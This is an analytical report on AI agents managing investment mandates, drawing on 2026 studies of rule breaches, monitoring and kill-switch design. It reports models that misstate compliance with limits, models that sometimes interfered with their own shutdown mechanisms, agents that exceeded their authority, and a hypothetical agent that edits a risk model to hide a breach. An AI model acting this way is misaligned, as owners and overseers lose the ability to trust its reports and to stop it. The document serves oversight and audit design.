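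In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a harder and more realistic task. Each model received $10,000 in simulated money to trade at live market prices for 30 days from 13 April 2026. Every four hours, it could buy or sell six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares.

The models received written rules in three ranks and had to follow the higher-ranked rule when two conflicted. System rules included a ceiling on borrowing. The client's firm limits included a cap of 15% on any one asset and a minimum of 10% in cash. The client also had preferences, such as keeping no more than 15% in cash and not sitting idle for two decisions in a row. An ordinary program checked each decision against the system rules and firm limits, together called the hard rules.

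| Model | Decisions that passed every hard rule | Return over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61% | 4.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same returns, so a client who looked only at returns would not have noticed that GPT-5.4 failed the hard rules about two and a half times as often.

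Most violations were of the 15% cap. GPT-5.4 broke it 31 times per 100 decisions and Qwen3-Max 36 times, usually because of bad arithmetic. On 5 May, for example, GPT-5.4 had about 13.7% of its account in the cryptocurrency Solana and wrote that "adding $600 keeps SOL below the 15% cap". On an account of just over $10,000, $600 is almost 6%. The checking program calculated the holding at 19.4% after that order, and at 28.0% after another $900 order two hours later.

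Both experiments tested Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2, so a difference between models cannot explain the contrast. In *OpenPM*, a model specified the final weight of each holding, so it could comply by never entering a number above 10%. In *LIVEMACE*, it specified the size of an order, so it had to add the order to the account's existing holdings and allow for price changes. The *LIVEMACE* prompt also described profit as the model's "primary mission", which may have led it to take more risk.

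Qwen3-Max also treated the cap as a target. It put exactly 15% of its account into the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so a price rise of about 5% took the holding over the cap, to 15.7%.

### When the rules pull against each other

The client's preference for having 30% to 70% of the holdings in Ethereum and Solana made the 15% cap harder to keep. If an account keeps 10% in cash and does not borrow, the two cryptocurrencies have to make up at least 27% of the account, or 13.5% each if the model splits the money evenly. If one of them then rises by 13% and nothing else moves, it reaches the cap. Even with both at the cap, they would make up only a third of the holdings, so the model could not reach most of the client's preferred range without breaking the cap.

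The breaches of the cap that Zhao, Fu and colleagues describe in detail all involve these two cryptocurrencies, so a preference that ranked below the cap probably pushed the models towards the cap. A human manager given these guidelines could have asked the client to change them before the account opened.

The pass rates also count some sensible decisions as failures. On 1 May, DeepSeek-V3.2's cash had slipped to 9.92% and its Ethereum holding had reached 15.06%. It sold $60 of Ethereum, which corrected both. The checking program still failed the decision because the account was outside the limits when the decision began. If price changes alone had caused the breach, most institutional clients would have treated it as passive and welcomed the sale. A fairer score would count the orders that created or enlarged a breach.

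### Orders that the market's rules forbid

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied rules that depend on recent prices and trades. A model starts with $100,000 and trades one imaginary stock for ten days, making three decisions a day. The price jumps by about 15% on the fourth day and drops by about 15% on the seventh. In a version based on China's stock market, the model may not sell short, sell shares it bought the same day, or trade when the price has moved more than 10% from the previous close. Other versions have looser or stricter rules. An ordinary program rejects invalid orders and records the model's stated reasons separately from the order.

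These are mostly stock market rules rather than a client's guidelines, but the model must still turn a written rule into a valid order. The researchers counted sessions in which the model never traded as having no rejections, and the last column below corrects for this.

| Model | Orders rejected, average of all sessions | Sessions without an order | Orders rejected, sessions with trading |
|---|---|---|---|
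| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 42.5% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.5% | 10.7% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 17.2% | 23% |

GPT-6 Astra has the lowest rate in the first column largely because it often did nothing. When it traded, it did slightly worse than Claude Fable.

All three models had higher rejection rates when told to be aggressive than when told to be conservative: 14.6% against 3.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 13.7% against 9.2% for Claude Fable, and 28.8% against 9.0% for Kimi K3. Inactivity again explains part of the difference, since GPT-6 Astra placed no orders in 85% of its conservative sessions. In the 11 or so where it did trade, about a fifth of its orders failed. The sample is small, but there is no sign in it that GPT-6 Astra checked its orders more carefully when told to be conservative.

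The models also received one of three objectives. One was to pursue only maximum profit and "push every boundary". Another was to avoid detection and look for loopholes. The third was to seek good risk-adjusted returns within the rules. The third is the best guide to ordinary use, because no asset owner would put either of the others in a mandate. Under it, rejections averaged 6.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 7.2% for Claude Fable and 17.6% for Kimi K3.

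The standard prompt left out some facts that the rejecting program used, such as how many shares the model had bought that day. To test whether this caused the errors, Luo and colleagues ran matching sessions in which the models saw the full record. GPT-6 Astra's rejection rate went from 7.7% to 7.8%, and Claude Fable's from 12.0% to 12.3%. There were too few sessions to rule out a modest benefit, but missing information was probably not the main problem.

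### Citing a rule and obeying it

In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro placed an order that broke the Chinese rules. The share had risen from $102.30 to $118.10, above the highest permitted price of $112.53. The model wrote that the 15.4% rise was far above the 10% limit, but then ordered the sale of 900 shares and wrote that the order complied with all the rules. It should have waited, because no order was valid at that price.

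The same run suggests that talk about compliance carries little information. The researchers counted how many decisions mentioned words such as "rule", "limit" or "comply", and found them in 89% of decisions. When they deleted the rules from the prompt, 84% of decisions still contained such words, while the share of orders that broke a rule rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. Writing the rules down therefore helped a good deal, but a client who read only the explanations would hardly have noticed that they were missing. (The prompt required a compliance statement with every decision, so the model had to write something.)

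A model can also obey the rules without mentioning them. In *LIVEMACE*, DeepSeek-V3.2 cited no rule in 14 of its 163 decisions. In one of these, it made several trades and satisfied every hard rule and preference. On another occasion, it reported that two holdings had broken the 15% cap and sold part of each to comply, although neither was above the cap. The report named the right rules in the right order, but the exact percentages it gave were wrong.

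*CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) found a similar gap between analysis and action when no rule was involved. Models managed US share portfolios in a year-long simulation on past data and then for four weeks at live prices. Their allocations systematically failed to follow their own stated analysis. On the researchers' measure, the gap was 0.30 in the simulation and 0.23 at live prices, and a second AI judge from a different model family supported the finding. Qu and Chen suggest that models learn the principles of a strategy from text but lack the practice needed to apply them. That explanation is plausible, but the size of the gap does not establish its cause.

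These results give an asset owner less reason to rely on a person who approves trades after reading the agent's reasons, because that person may approve an order that contradicts them. The order itself has to be compared with the limits.

### Can another model catch the mistake?

Luo and colleagues also used AI models as monitors. In one task, they showed the model up to nine trades and asked whether a marked one was part of a manipulation, such as a trader buying and selling similar amounts to create false activity. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of manipulative trades the model flagged and the share of its flags that were correct into a single score of up to 100%.

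At first, some account names hinted at the trader's role. When the researchers replaced them with neutral names and left the trades unchanged, scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. Claude Fable dropped from 83.5% to 70.0%. The lower figure is the relevant one because real wrongdoers don't use account names that reveal their role. A simple statistical classifier scored 89.2% without the revealing names, but it had the advantage of training on 900 labelled examples of the same kinds of manipulation.

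In another task, the models judged 256 orders that DeepSeek V4 Pro had placed as a trader. Half of the orders were invalid. Claude Fable's results depended heavily on what else it saw:

| What the monitor received | Invalid orders accepted, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Rules, account and order | 8 |
| The same, plus the trader's reasons | 19 |
| The same, plus the reasons and an instruction to check each figure | 2 |

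Claude Fable rejected no valid orders in these tests, so the improvement in the last row did not come from rejecting every order. Neither the trader's reasons nor the instruction to check had a clear effect on the other three models. The prompt had already warned every monitor not to treat the trader's reasons as authoritative, but this was evidently not enough for Claude Fable.

Nearly all the mistakes involved orders that needed more cash or shares than the account had. None of the four monitors accepted an order that broke the price limit or the ban on same-day resale. Claude Fable caught all such orders as a monitor, yet it submitted rule-breaking orders as a trader. Separating the two jobs may help even when the same model does both. But an ordinary program had already classified all 256 orders correctly, because every rule was numerical.

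### Limits on losses

A client may care more about how much the account can lose than about the size of each holding. In *PortBench*, Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) gave ten models conservative, balanced and aggressive client profiles, each with limits on exposure and drawdown. The models managed portfolios of shares, bonds, commodities, property, cryptocurrency and cash on historical data.

In 2024, when markets were rising, every model stayed within the drawdown limit for every profile. In tests on three periods of falling markets between 2015 and 2022, all ten models broke the conservative limit in at least one period, one broke the balanced limit, and none broke the aggressive one. Under the balanced profile, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the smallest drawdown of any model in 2024, at 6.6%, but the largest during the COVID-19 crash, at 22.2%.

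A pre-trade check cannot enforce a limit like this, because whether an order breaks it depends on later prices. The models could comply only by holding safer portfolios before the fall or selling early enough. Their training data may also have included accounts of these crashes, which should have made the test easier than a real crisis.

Some models hardly changed their portfolios to suit the client. DeepSeek V4 Pro's volatility in 2024 was 9.9% under the conservative profile and 9.7% under the aggressive one, whereas GLM-5.1's was 11.0% and 17.9%, roughly what a client would expect. DeepSeek's aggressive portfolio easily met the drawdown limit but did not take the extra risk the client wanted. As with closet indexing, a check for breaches would not detect this problem.

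### What simulations cannot show

Simulated markets are more orderly than real ones. *ReguSim* fills every valid order immediately and in full, and *OpenPM* assumes that the agent's trades do not move prices. In a real account, a large order may be only partly filled when the agent makes its next decision.

In a separate part of the *LIVEMACE* experiment, the simulated account was slow to show completed trades. When Gemini 3.1 Pro bought or sold and the account showed no change, it assumed a delay and placed the same order several more times. The researchers discarded the run and fixed the fault, which was reasonable for a comparison of models. But real accounts can also update late, and an agent that repeats an order until the account shows the trade could break almost any cap.

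The experiments were also short. The *LIVEMACE* test of written rules lasted 30 days, and the models in *ReguSim* could not remember their previous decisions. Institutional mandates often run for years, so even rare errors accumulate. An agent with a 1% chance of a breach in each daily decision has a 92% chance of at least one breach in a year of 250 trading days. The tests also kept the rules fixed, whereas clients may amend their guidelines during a mandate. Companies may also merge, and the AI developer may replace the model.

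Better models may reduce the errors. *OpenPM* and *LIVEMACE* used models that are now at least a generation old, and a newer one would probably not add 13.7% and 6% incorrectly. But *ReguSim* tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in late September 2026, and both still submitted invalid orders. It is also unclear whether human managers would do better, because the researchers compared the models only with one another and with simple rules, and the rate of breaches by human managers in separate accounts is unknown.

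Vague clauses are the largest gap in the evidence, because researchers need a correct answer to score a test and so mostly choose rules that a program can check. The *LIVEMACE* preferences come closest to standards of judgement, since some allow exceptions for a good reason, such as an unusually promising trade. Zhao, Fu and colleagues had AI judges grade how well the models explained their handling of the rules. Three judges gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.88, 0.78 and 0.65 out of 1 for the same decisions, although they broadly agreed on which models were better. Testing a clause like LACERA's on tobacco would be even harder, because experts would first have to agree on which securities count as equivalent.

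## How would a mandate for an AI capital allocator be written and audited?

An asset owner could keep most of the limits in an ordinary mandate, because a list of permitted assets or a 5% cap applies to an order regardless of who or what placed it. Clauses that work through a manager's income, career or liability can't influence an AI capital allocator, which has none of these, but they can influence the firm that runs it. A mandate therefore has to bind the firm through a contract and the AI through software that can reject its orders.

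Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, argue that institutions already have the document they need. In their system, 44 AI agents forecast returns, propose portfolios, criticise each other's proposals and combine them. A single investment policy statement, in which the institution sets its objectives and limits, governs all 44, and Ang and his co-authors say this requires no new governance infrastructure. (All three co-founded the firm Altbridge, so they may have a commercial interest in the idea.) They are largely right about the limits, but several other clauses need rewriting:

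| Clause | For an AI capital allocator | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted assets and caps | Keep | A program can test any order against them |
| Separate custody | Keep | The agent cannot alter the custodian's records |
| Breach records | Keep, and add blocked orders | Software can record attempts as well as trades |
| Termination at any time | Keep, and specify how to stop the agent | An agent can trade until it loses access |
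| Notice of changes in key staff | Replace with approval of changes to the model | The model now does much of their work |
| Sub-delegation | Extend to other agents | One agent can pass work to another in seconds |
| List of people who may give instructions | Keep, and verify each instruction | An agent may mistake text in a document for an order |
| Standard of care | Apply to the firm | Nobody can sue the agent |
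| Performance fee, fear of dismissal, personal liability | Apply to the firm only | The agent has no income, career or assets |

Disconnecting an AI agent removes it but doesn't deter other agents, whereas dismissing a human manager also gives other managers a reason to behave. The firm that runs the agent still has a reason to avoid losing the client.

### Control without pay

In *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026) study a wealth manager who delegates work to an AI system. They assume that the system has no interests of its own, does not choose how much effort to make, and carries out whatever specification it receives. The manager then has nothing to gain from paying the system differently and can control it only through the specification and information it receives. This is close to Holmström's problem of delegation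 without payment, in which the owner can control the agent only by limiting what it may choose.

An AI agent's bias would come from its training or a badly written objective, and the owner would rarely know how large it was. In the earlier example about how much to hold in shares, the best cap was 90% for a bias of 10 percentage points and 60% for a bias of 40. An owner who thinks these two biases equally likely should set the cap at about 71%. This is tighter than the 75% that suits the average bias of 25 points, because large biases do disproportionate harm. Uncertainty about an agent is therefore a reason for tighter limits, which the owner could loosen if the agent does well in tests.

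Developers do have something like pay, because they train many agents by rewarding good results. In *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) tested whether such rewards could make an agent keep to a mandate. Their agents, small neural networks rather than language models, divided a portfolio among ten exchange-traded funds every day. Six rules limited concentration and the amounts in shares, bonds and commodities, and the limits changed with a separate model's classification of the market as rising, falling or in crisis. The test ran from January 2021 to May 2026.

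| Approach | Days in breach | Total return | Return per unit of volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for returns only | 97.9% | 92.2% | 0.69 |
| Reward for returns, minus a penalty for breaches | 33.4% | 58.7% | 0.74 |
| Compliance as a separate training goal | 4.8% | 39.8% | 0.60 |
| Simple allocator with outside enforcement | 0% | 58.1% | 0.80 |

The penalty worked like a fine that a manager pays out of a performance fee. The agent could still gain by breaking a rule if the extra return exceeded the deduction. The comparison included only one penalty size, so a larger one might have worked better. Treating compliance as a separate goal worked much better, but the agent still broke the rules on 4.8% of days, or about 12 days a year, and on 25% of the 97 crisis days. The simple allocator did not forecast returns. It began with equal weights and changed them only as far as the rules required,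 yet it had no breaches and the best return for its risk.

Yıldız and colleagues conclude that a check on the agent's orders is "non-negotiable" in real use. Training the agent to comply with the mandate still helps, because the check then changes fewer orders and the portfolio stays closer to the one the agent selected.

Fees can still distort an agent's decisions through the firm that writes its instructions. Kurz and colleagues simulated eight decisions in which the system weighed the client's interests against the manager's. In six, it chose a higher tier of service than was best for the client, which cost the client between €1,178 and €2,264 and earned the manager between €3,062 and €10,381. Kurz and colleagues favour stating the weights openly, since a manager's interests influence the service even when nobody writes them down.

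However, even an open statement can mislead. Suppose the instructions give the client's outcome a weight of 95% and the manager's 5%, but measure the client's in units of €20,000 and the manager's in units of €1,000. One euro for the manager then counts slightly more than one euro for the client. An asset owner should therefore ask to see the agent's whole objective, including the units.

### Model versions and other agents

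For an AI, a clause like LACERA's on changes in senior staff would have to cover the model, its instructions, its tools and its data sources, because a change in any of them can alter how the agent invests. The manager may not control when these changes happen, because, as Ang and colleagues point out, AI providers update and withdraw models. Ang and colleagues recommend fixing the model version for each review cycle, repeating a standard set of tests, and saving the prompts and outputs behind every decision. Saving the outputs matters because the same model can answer the same prompt differently.

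An owner could go further and require approval before the model version changes. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) is a design for software that sits between an agent and the services it uses. The owner digitally signs a mandate that names the model version, and a new version would have no authority until the owner signed again. This is safer than a report after the event, but a provider might withdraw the old version before the owner has approved the next one. The mandate should therefore name a substitute, such as an earlier version, an index-tracking program or a person.

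Before approving an AI allocator, the owner can demand far more evidence than a human manager could provide. If a new version makes 300 independent test decisions without a breach, the owner can be 95% confident that its breach rate is below 1% in situations like those tested. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions without a breach. No pension fund could put a human manager through that many trials, or repeat them whenever the manager's thinking changed. Because the results apply only to similar situations, the tests should include falling markets, mergers and missing data.

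Agents can also delegate to other agents. Under Racioppi's rules, an agent can pass on only authority it already has, and the second agent's mandate cannot include more tools, looser conditions or a later end date than the first agent's. A payment that needs human confirmation under the original mandate still needs it when another agent makes the payment.

Forbidding an agent to delegate more authority than it has does not necessarily limit the total. Suppose an agent may buy up to $10 million of shares a day and delegates to ten other agents, each with the same limit. Together, the ten could buy $100 million a day. Racioppi lists the interaction between such quotas and delegation as an open design question. The simplest solution is to have all the agents share one daily limit.

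### One order in a $100 million fund

Suppose an asset owner gives an agent a $100 million fund with a 5% cap on each issuer. The agent holds $4.2 million of a company's shares and orders another $1.4 million, which would take the holding to 5.6%. A pre-trade check outside the agent allows $0.8 million of the order, which brings the holding to 5%, then blocks the other $0.6 million and logs the attempt. The risk program in *OpenPM* trims portfolios in much the same way, and each run produces a report on how well the agent kept to its limits.

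The log should contain the order, the prices and holdings used in the calculation, and the versions of the rule and the model. Having the agent state the percentage it expects to hold after each order would also help. If an order breaches the cap and the agent gave 4.9%, it miscalculated, and a calculator might solve the problem. If it gave 5.6%, it misread or disregarded the cap, which is more worrying. The stated percentage is more useful than a written explanation because a program can compare it with the actual one.

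Trimming an order can have side effects. If the agent had sold $1.4 million of a competitor's shares to pay for the purchase, the fund would be left with $0.6 million in unplanned cash. The check should therefore treat linked orders as one and either trim both or send both back.

The company's shares then rise by 8% while other prices stay the same. The holding is worth $5.4 million in a fund of $100.4 million, or about 5.4%. This is a passive breach. The mandate might allow 30 days to correct it, during which the agent may hold or sell the shares but not buy more. Selling $0.38 million would bring the holding back to 5%.

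The owner could avoid many such breaches with a lower limit for purchases. With a purchase limit of 4.6%, for example, the same 8% rise would have taken the holding only to 4.95%. But the agent could have bought only $0.4 million, so the lower limit reduces its discretion as well as the number of corrections.

If the check had failed and the shares had instead fallen by 10%, the extra $0.6 million would have lost $60,000. A firm that runs the agent for a client should pay for that loss, as it would for any other active breach. An owner that runs its own agent has no manager to claim from, and could recover the loss from the software supplier only if their contract provided for it.

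### Can anyone write a complete mandate for an AI?

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2018 that specifying what an AI system should do resembles writing a contract. Contracts are always incomplete because nobody can foresee and describe every situation. Courts, customs and a shared sense of what is reasonable fill the gaps. An AI system does not automatically have access to these, so a longer list of rules will not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need to learn how people fill such gaps.

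Kurz and colleagues distinguish the ways a gap can arise. Suppose a pension fund will need $30 million in cash next year. The trustees may forget to tell the manager, which is a failure of disclosure. The manager may know but leave it out of the agent's instructions, which is a failure of translation. Or the agent may buy illiquid property even though its instructions mention the need for cash, which is a failure of execution. A compliance check based on the agent's instructions can detect only a failure of execution.

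In their simulation, the system followed its instructions faithfully, but two portfolios lacked enough liquid assets because those instructions left out the client's future payments. In a separate test, AI agents reached the specified decision in all 96 runs, including some that began with missing or conflicting information, which the agents could clarify by asking questions. This is a much better record than in *LIVEMACE*, probably because these agents also had calculators that worked out the result of every option. If better tools eliminate most execution mistakes, a larger share of the remaining failures will come from what people did not specify. CFA Institute's *AI in Asset Management* (2026) also lists poorly specified objectives among the weaknesses of autonomous investment systems.

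An agent can follow every rule in a mandate and still miss its purpose. Yıldız and colleagues wanted their agent to hold fewer shares in a crisis than in a rising market. When they rewrote the rules so that one portfolio could satisfy them in all conditions, the agent stopped breaking them, but the difference between its highest and lowest average shareholdings fell from 26 percentage points to 1. A breach report would not have revealed this problem. The owner can catch it before the agent starts by checking whether one portfolio satisfies the rules for every kind of market.

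One reason to set a few hard limits outside the agent is that the mandate will have gaps. A 5% cap on any one holding keeps the loss from a company's collapse to about 5% of the fund, whether the agent bought the shares because of a bad forecast, a vague objective or a false news story. The cap works even if the agent doesn't understand it. In incidents disclosed during 2026, AI agents exceeded the authority their operators had given them, which is a strong reason not to rely on instructions alone.

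Hard limits cannot make the agent invest well, though, and Woodford's Guernsey listings show that a portfolio can satisfy a limit while defeating its purpose. Racioppi similarly writes that his constraints "bound *authority*, not *judgment*". The sensible combination is a short list of hard limits that the agent cannot change and a general duty of care on the firm.

The mandate also needs a procedure for situations it does not cover. Racioppi's software permits an action, asks a person to confirm it or refuses it, and it refuses anything the mandate does not mention. Refusing by default is safe for payments, but in investment doing nothing can be costly. If shareholders in a takeover have until Friday to choose between cash and new shares, a system that refuses both will receive whatever the offer gives shareholders who do not choose. Someone has to be available to decide before the deadline.

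Ang and colleagues keep some flexibility by dividing their policy into hard limits and softer targets. The list of 18 asset classes and the 6% cap on tracking error are hard limits. The AI agents may miss the targets for return, volatility and drawdown if they explain why in a memo to the investment committee. In an example from March 2026, the recommended portfolio had a forecast volatility of 7.5%, below the target range of 8% to 12%. Its largest drawdown in a simulation of the past 30 years was 25.6%, slightly worse than the target of 25%. A committee could reasonably accept both misses. But an AI agent acting as chief risk officer enforces the hard limits, so an owner would still need a check outside that system.

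### Three questions for a manager

Angelo Calvello's *Agents on the Org Chart* (Institutional Investor, November 2026) suggests that asset owners need to know what a manager's AI agents can do, who watches them and whether the kill switch works. Calvello imagines a hedge fund with three agents, each with a human supervisor. Atlas researches trades, Sentinel compares the portfolio's risk with its limits, and Ledger reconciles positions and drafts client reports.

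An agent may be able to do more than its job title suggests. The organisation chart may show that Atlas only drafts ideas, even though its login can place orders. The owner should ask for each agent's actual permissions at the broker and the custodian, and for the largest trade or transfer it could make without human involvement.

Sentinel and Ledger do not provide independent supervision, because the manager runs both. If all three agents use the same language model, they may also make the same mistakes. Ang and colleagues regard this as the risk most likely to concern a chief investment officer, since 21 methods that look different can all end up making the same bet without anyone noticing. They suggest using models from several developers alongside ordinary programs. Even then, the client's reports would come from the manager, as they did at Allianz, so the client needs a record of the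 holdings directly from the custodian.

The kill switch should be tested under realistic conditions. Organisations often have one that they have never tested this way, according to INFORMS (2026), the operations research society. Calvello cites research with more than 100,000 trials in which several leading models sometimes interfered with their shutdown mechanism so that they could finish their task, at rates of up to 97% in some settings. The trials used simulated tasks, not live portfolios, but the result is a good reason to cut off the agent's access at the broker instead of telling it to stop.

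An owner could require a quarterly drill in stopping the agent and measure the time between the decision to stop and the last order the broker accepts. If an agent can trade $0.5 million a minute, a 20-minute delay allows another $10 million of trades. The drill should also check that a named person can take over the positions, because the agent might be stopped partway through a set of trades. If it had bought shares but not yet sold futures to reduce the risk, the fund would be more exposed than if it had completed both trades or made neither.

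INFORMS proposes a general test of whether an organisation can show that every action by an agent was bounded, authorised and reversible. Trades are usually not reversible, because a fund can sell shares it bought by mistake but may not get its money back. Limits on size therefore matter more in investment than in work where someone can restore the previous version of a file.

### What to measure

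The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that financial regulation already requires pre-trade limits, kill switches and detailed records for algorithmic trading. It recommends that trading agents also have explicit risk budgets, independent monitoring and records that support an investigation. These recommendations do not specify which figures an asset owner should look at. The measures in the table are proposals, not established practice.

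| Measure | Calculation | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the risk budget | Forecast tracking error divided by its limit | Close to 100%, or close to zero |
| Blocked orders | Number per 1,000 orders | A sudden rise, or none for months |
| Human overrides | Blocks lifted, exceptions approved and permitted trades stopped | People approve everything |
| Amendments | Every change to a limit, definition or risk model, with its author | An agent made the change, or it came just before a limit would bind |
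| Independent coverage | AI-run capital under independently checked limits, as a share of all AI-run capital | The share falls as AI-run capital grows |

The portfolio in Ang and colleagues' example had a forecast tracking error of 2.41%, which used 40% of its risk budget. Usage near 100% leaves little room for volatility to rise, while usage near zero may mean that the owner is paying for closet indexing. The trend is often more informative than the level. An agent whose usage goes from 40% to 90% in a month has changed its behaviour, even though it has complied throughout.

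An agent with no blocked orders may be very careful, or the check may not be working. The owner can find out by submitting a few test orders that break the rules, in an account without real money. The owner can also compare the number of blocked orders before and after a model change. If an agent normally has about 10 blocked orders a month and a new version has 20 from the same number of orders, the odds of that happening by chance are below one in 200.

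Overrides show whether human supervision has any effect. If a committee approved all of the last 200 exceptions, the explanations may all have been good, or the committee may have stopped reading them. Ang and colleagues suggest requiring the committee to record its response to each explanation. An owner could also occasionally submit a fake exception that a careful reader would reject.

Ang and colleagues let one agent rewrite the code and instructions of the others to improve their forecasts, with human approval for larger changes. That agent cannot edit the investment policy or the related compliance files. The ban should also cover the risk model. If an agent lowered every estimated variance and covariance by 36%, forecast tracking error would fall by 20%, so a portfolio at 7% would appear to be at 5.6%, within the 6% limit.

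The record of amendments is useful only if nobody can edit it undetected. In Racioppi's design, each entry includes a code calculated from the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the code in the next one. An outside service regularly timestamps the log, which makes later tampering visible. An operator could still remove entries added since the last timestamp. Racioppi has published a plan for testing the system but no results yet.

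Independent coverage should count only the assets whose limits are checked by someone outside the firm. Suppose a firm lets AI agents run $10 billion. A custodian checks the limits on $6 billion, only the firm's own software checks another $3 billion, and the last $1 billion relies on written instructions to the agent. Coverage is then 60%. The firm should report coverage separately for each kind of limit, because an account can have an independent cap on its balance but nothing that enforces diversification, as at Robinhood. With comparable figures from many firms, a regulator could see whether independent checks were keeping up with the growth of money run by AI.

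### One model, many owners

An agent can comply with every owner's mandate while building a combined position that no owner would have approved. Suppose 400 owners each give the same agent $100 million, with a 5% cap on any issuer. The agent puts 4% of every fund into a company worth $8 billion. Each owner has $4 million in the company, which is within the cap, but together they own $1.6 billion, or 20% of it.

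If investors trade $40 million of the shares a day and the agent can account for a quarter of that, one fund could sell its holding in less than half a day. All 400 selling together would need 160 trading days, or nearly eight months. A liquidity check on a single account would miss this because it assumes the other accounts are not selling.

Human managers with the same benchmark can crowd into the same shares too, but copies of one model given similar instructions may behave even more alike. Suppose each of 400 agents manages one account and has a 1% chance of a serious mistake on any day. If the mistakes are independent, about four accounts will suffer one on a typical day. If all the agents use one model and make the same mistakes together, all 400 accounts will be hit at once on about one day in 100. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the second case is much more dangerous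 for the market. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns of a similar problem within organisations, where a weakness in a shared model can spread to all the agents that use it.

Replacing the model could also cause many accounts to trade at once. If a new version set the company's target weight one percentage point lower, the 400 funds would have to sell $400 million of shares, equal to ten days of market trading in the stock. The operator could switch the accounts over gradually, but the first to sell would probably get better prices. The operator would therefore need a fair rule for the order, such as rotating it with each update.

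A firm that runs all 400 accounts can add up their holdings and cap the total. If it limited its clients to 5% of the company between them, they could hold $400 million, or $1 million each. That is 1% of each fund, which would be far tighter than the 5% cap in the mandates. Before they sign, owners should know about the shared limit and how the firm decides who may buy when the total is close to it.

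If 400 managers license the same model, perhaps no one will know how much money they run with it in total. Each manager sees only its own clients' holdings, and the developer may see requests to the model without knowing what the accounts own. Racioppi's design does not yet deal with mandates from several organisations whose limits conflict. An asset owner can at least ask its manager how much other money the firm runs with the same model and similar instructions. To find the total across firms, a regulator would have to collect the holdings along with the name and version of the model used to manage them.
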